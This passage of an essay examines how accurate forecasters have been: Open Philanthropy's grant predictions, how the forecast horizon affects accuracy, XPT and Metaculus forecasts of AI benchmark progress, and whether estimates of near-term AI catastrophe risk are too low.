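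Open Philanthropy's staff also forecast the results of their grants, for example whether a charity would hire a certain number of people by a given date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 743 of these forecasts that had been scored. The staff were fairly well calibrated overall, but their resolution was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Their Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 they would have earned by always answering 50%. Calibration may be easier to learn than resolution, because it mainly requires people to know the limits of their knowledge, whereas resolution takes research. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

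Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon. About half of the organisation's forecasts had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. Staff also usually scored their own predictions, which could have made the results look better than they were.

### Why longer questions can look easier

These studies mostly compare different questions at different horizons, so they don't isolate the effect of time. Question writers may choose slow trends for five-year questions and close elections for one-month questions. Prieto suspects this happened with the grant forecasts, because staff may have avoided long-range questions that seemed hopelessly uncertain.

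The following invented Brier scores show how the choice of questions can reverse the result.

| | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Election questions | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Population questions | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Average of all questions asked | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Forecasts about elections and population both get less accurate as the horizon lengthens. But four-fifths of the one-year questions concern elections and four-fifths of the five-year questions concern population, which is easier to forecast, so the overall average improves. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Dillon considers it a very plausible explanation for the PredictionBook results and points to an earlier analysis that found signs of it there.

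A better test scores forecasts of the same event made at several horizons. For example, researchers could compare forecasts from 1988, 1997 and 2005 of whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by the end of 2006. Only the horizon and the available information would change, not the difficulty of the event. The Good Judgment Project results come close to this test because people could forecast a question repeatedly until it closed. The Metaculus comparison partly meets it, since many of its questions appear at more than one horizon. In both, accuracy improved as the outcome approached, at least for ordinary forecasters.

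The 25-year study falls in between. The same people answered questions about the same countries at every horizon, which removes differences in subject. But "within 5 years" and "within 25 years" describe different events, and each country has more chances to change in the longer period.

Every year from now on, a panel could estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. If the estimates moved steadily in one direction, that would suggest, even before 2050, that the early ones had a predictable error. Possible increases and decreases in a well-reasoned forecast should balance out when each is weighted by its size and probability.

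### AI forecasts that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

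| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they were not independent, because faster progress in language models drove all four. Counting them as a single surprise gives a ratio of about 2.5, so the evidence that the experts understood AI better is between weak and strong.

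Forecasters underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Adjusting all forecasts to fit a general rule such as "experts expect too little change" would therefore have made the climate forecasts worse.

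Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued, which favored these rules. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. This is a reason for caution about forecasts for 2100, because trend extrapolation can't predict what happens when AI reaches abilities that no earlier system had.

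Other AI forecasts have also been too cautious about benchmark scores. Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament with prize money in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Some of these measures are poor indicators of AI progress. For example, the computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Accuracy was about the same for horizons under a year and horizons of about two years, though this comparison also involves different questions at each horizon.

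The same tournament's forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though Prieto found that chance could explain the difference. AI therefore exceeded expectations on benchmarks but not in its economic effects. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after, so the pattern may have changed since.

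### Whether near-term risk estimates are too low

If people keep underestimating AI progress, their estimates of catastrophe by 2030 might also seem too low. Under the arrival-time model, the risk comes earlier if dangerous AI arrives earlier. The size of the correction depends on how much of the risk estimate is based on when dangerous AI arrives.

The next table uses LEAP's conditional forecasts to show roughly how the overall risk estimate changes with the weight given to each scenario. The panel's risk estimates for slow, moderate and rapid progress stay fixed. The first row uses the experts' 2025 weights, which only approximate probabilities.

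| Weight on slow, moderate and rapid progress | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2100 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28%, 49%, 23% | 0.3% | 5% | 17-fold |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 0.55% | 7% | 13-fold |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 1% | 10% | 10-fold |

Underestimating progress could therefore make the panel's 2030 figure too low by a factor of about three at most. It would also make the curve too steep, because correcting the error would raise the 2030 figure proportionally more than the 2100 figure. The experts would give an estimate above 1% for 2030 only if they came to see rapid progress as more dangerous, or expected faster progress than the rapid-progress scenario describes.

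Timing matters more for the XPT's superforecasters. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and domain experts gave 9%. If all the risk of catastrophe by 2030 came from AGI, the superforecasters' 0.01% estimate would imply a 1% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived, and the AI experts' 0.35% would imply about 4%. Superforecasters who kept that 1% but adopted the experts' timeline would raise their overall estimate ninefold to 0.09%, about a quarter of the experts' figure. Timing could therefore explain most of the proportional gap between the groups, although these numbers are very small and a statement by one philosopher is an imperfect measure of when AGI arrives.

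Still, the benchmark results don't directly measure how dangerous AI systems are once they arrive. A forecaster can be wrong about when AI will win a mathematics medal and right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity. The forecaster may even have overestimated the danger, since systems have arrived years earlier than forecasters expected and no catastrophe has followed. That is reassuring only to someone who thought such systems would be very dangerous, because someone who expected a 1% annual risk would already have thought a safe year 99% likely.

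Forecasters have also had time to update their views. The XPT's participants answered in 2022, and LEAP's experts answered in May and June 2026, after most of these surprises. Raising the 2026 figures because of errors made in 2022 could count the same evidence twice.

In the XPT, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views of long-term risk, so it gives little guidance on which way to adjust long-term estimates. But the accuracy scores covered carbon capture and biological weapons as well as AI, which may have hidden a relationship specific to AI forecasts. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including Bostrom's judgment on whether AGI exists and the share of adults in work in rich countries. Those outcomes will show whether people who forecast AI well eight years ahead see the rest of the century differently from less accurate forecasters.
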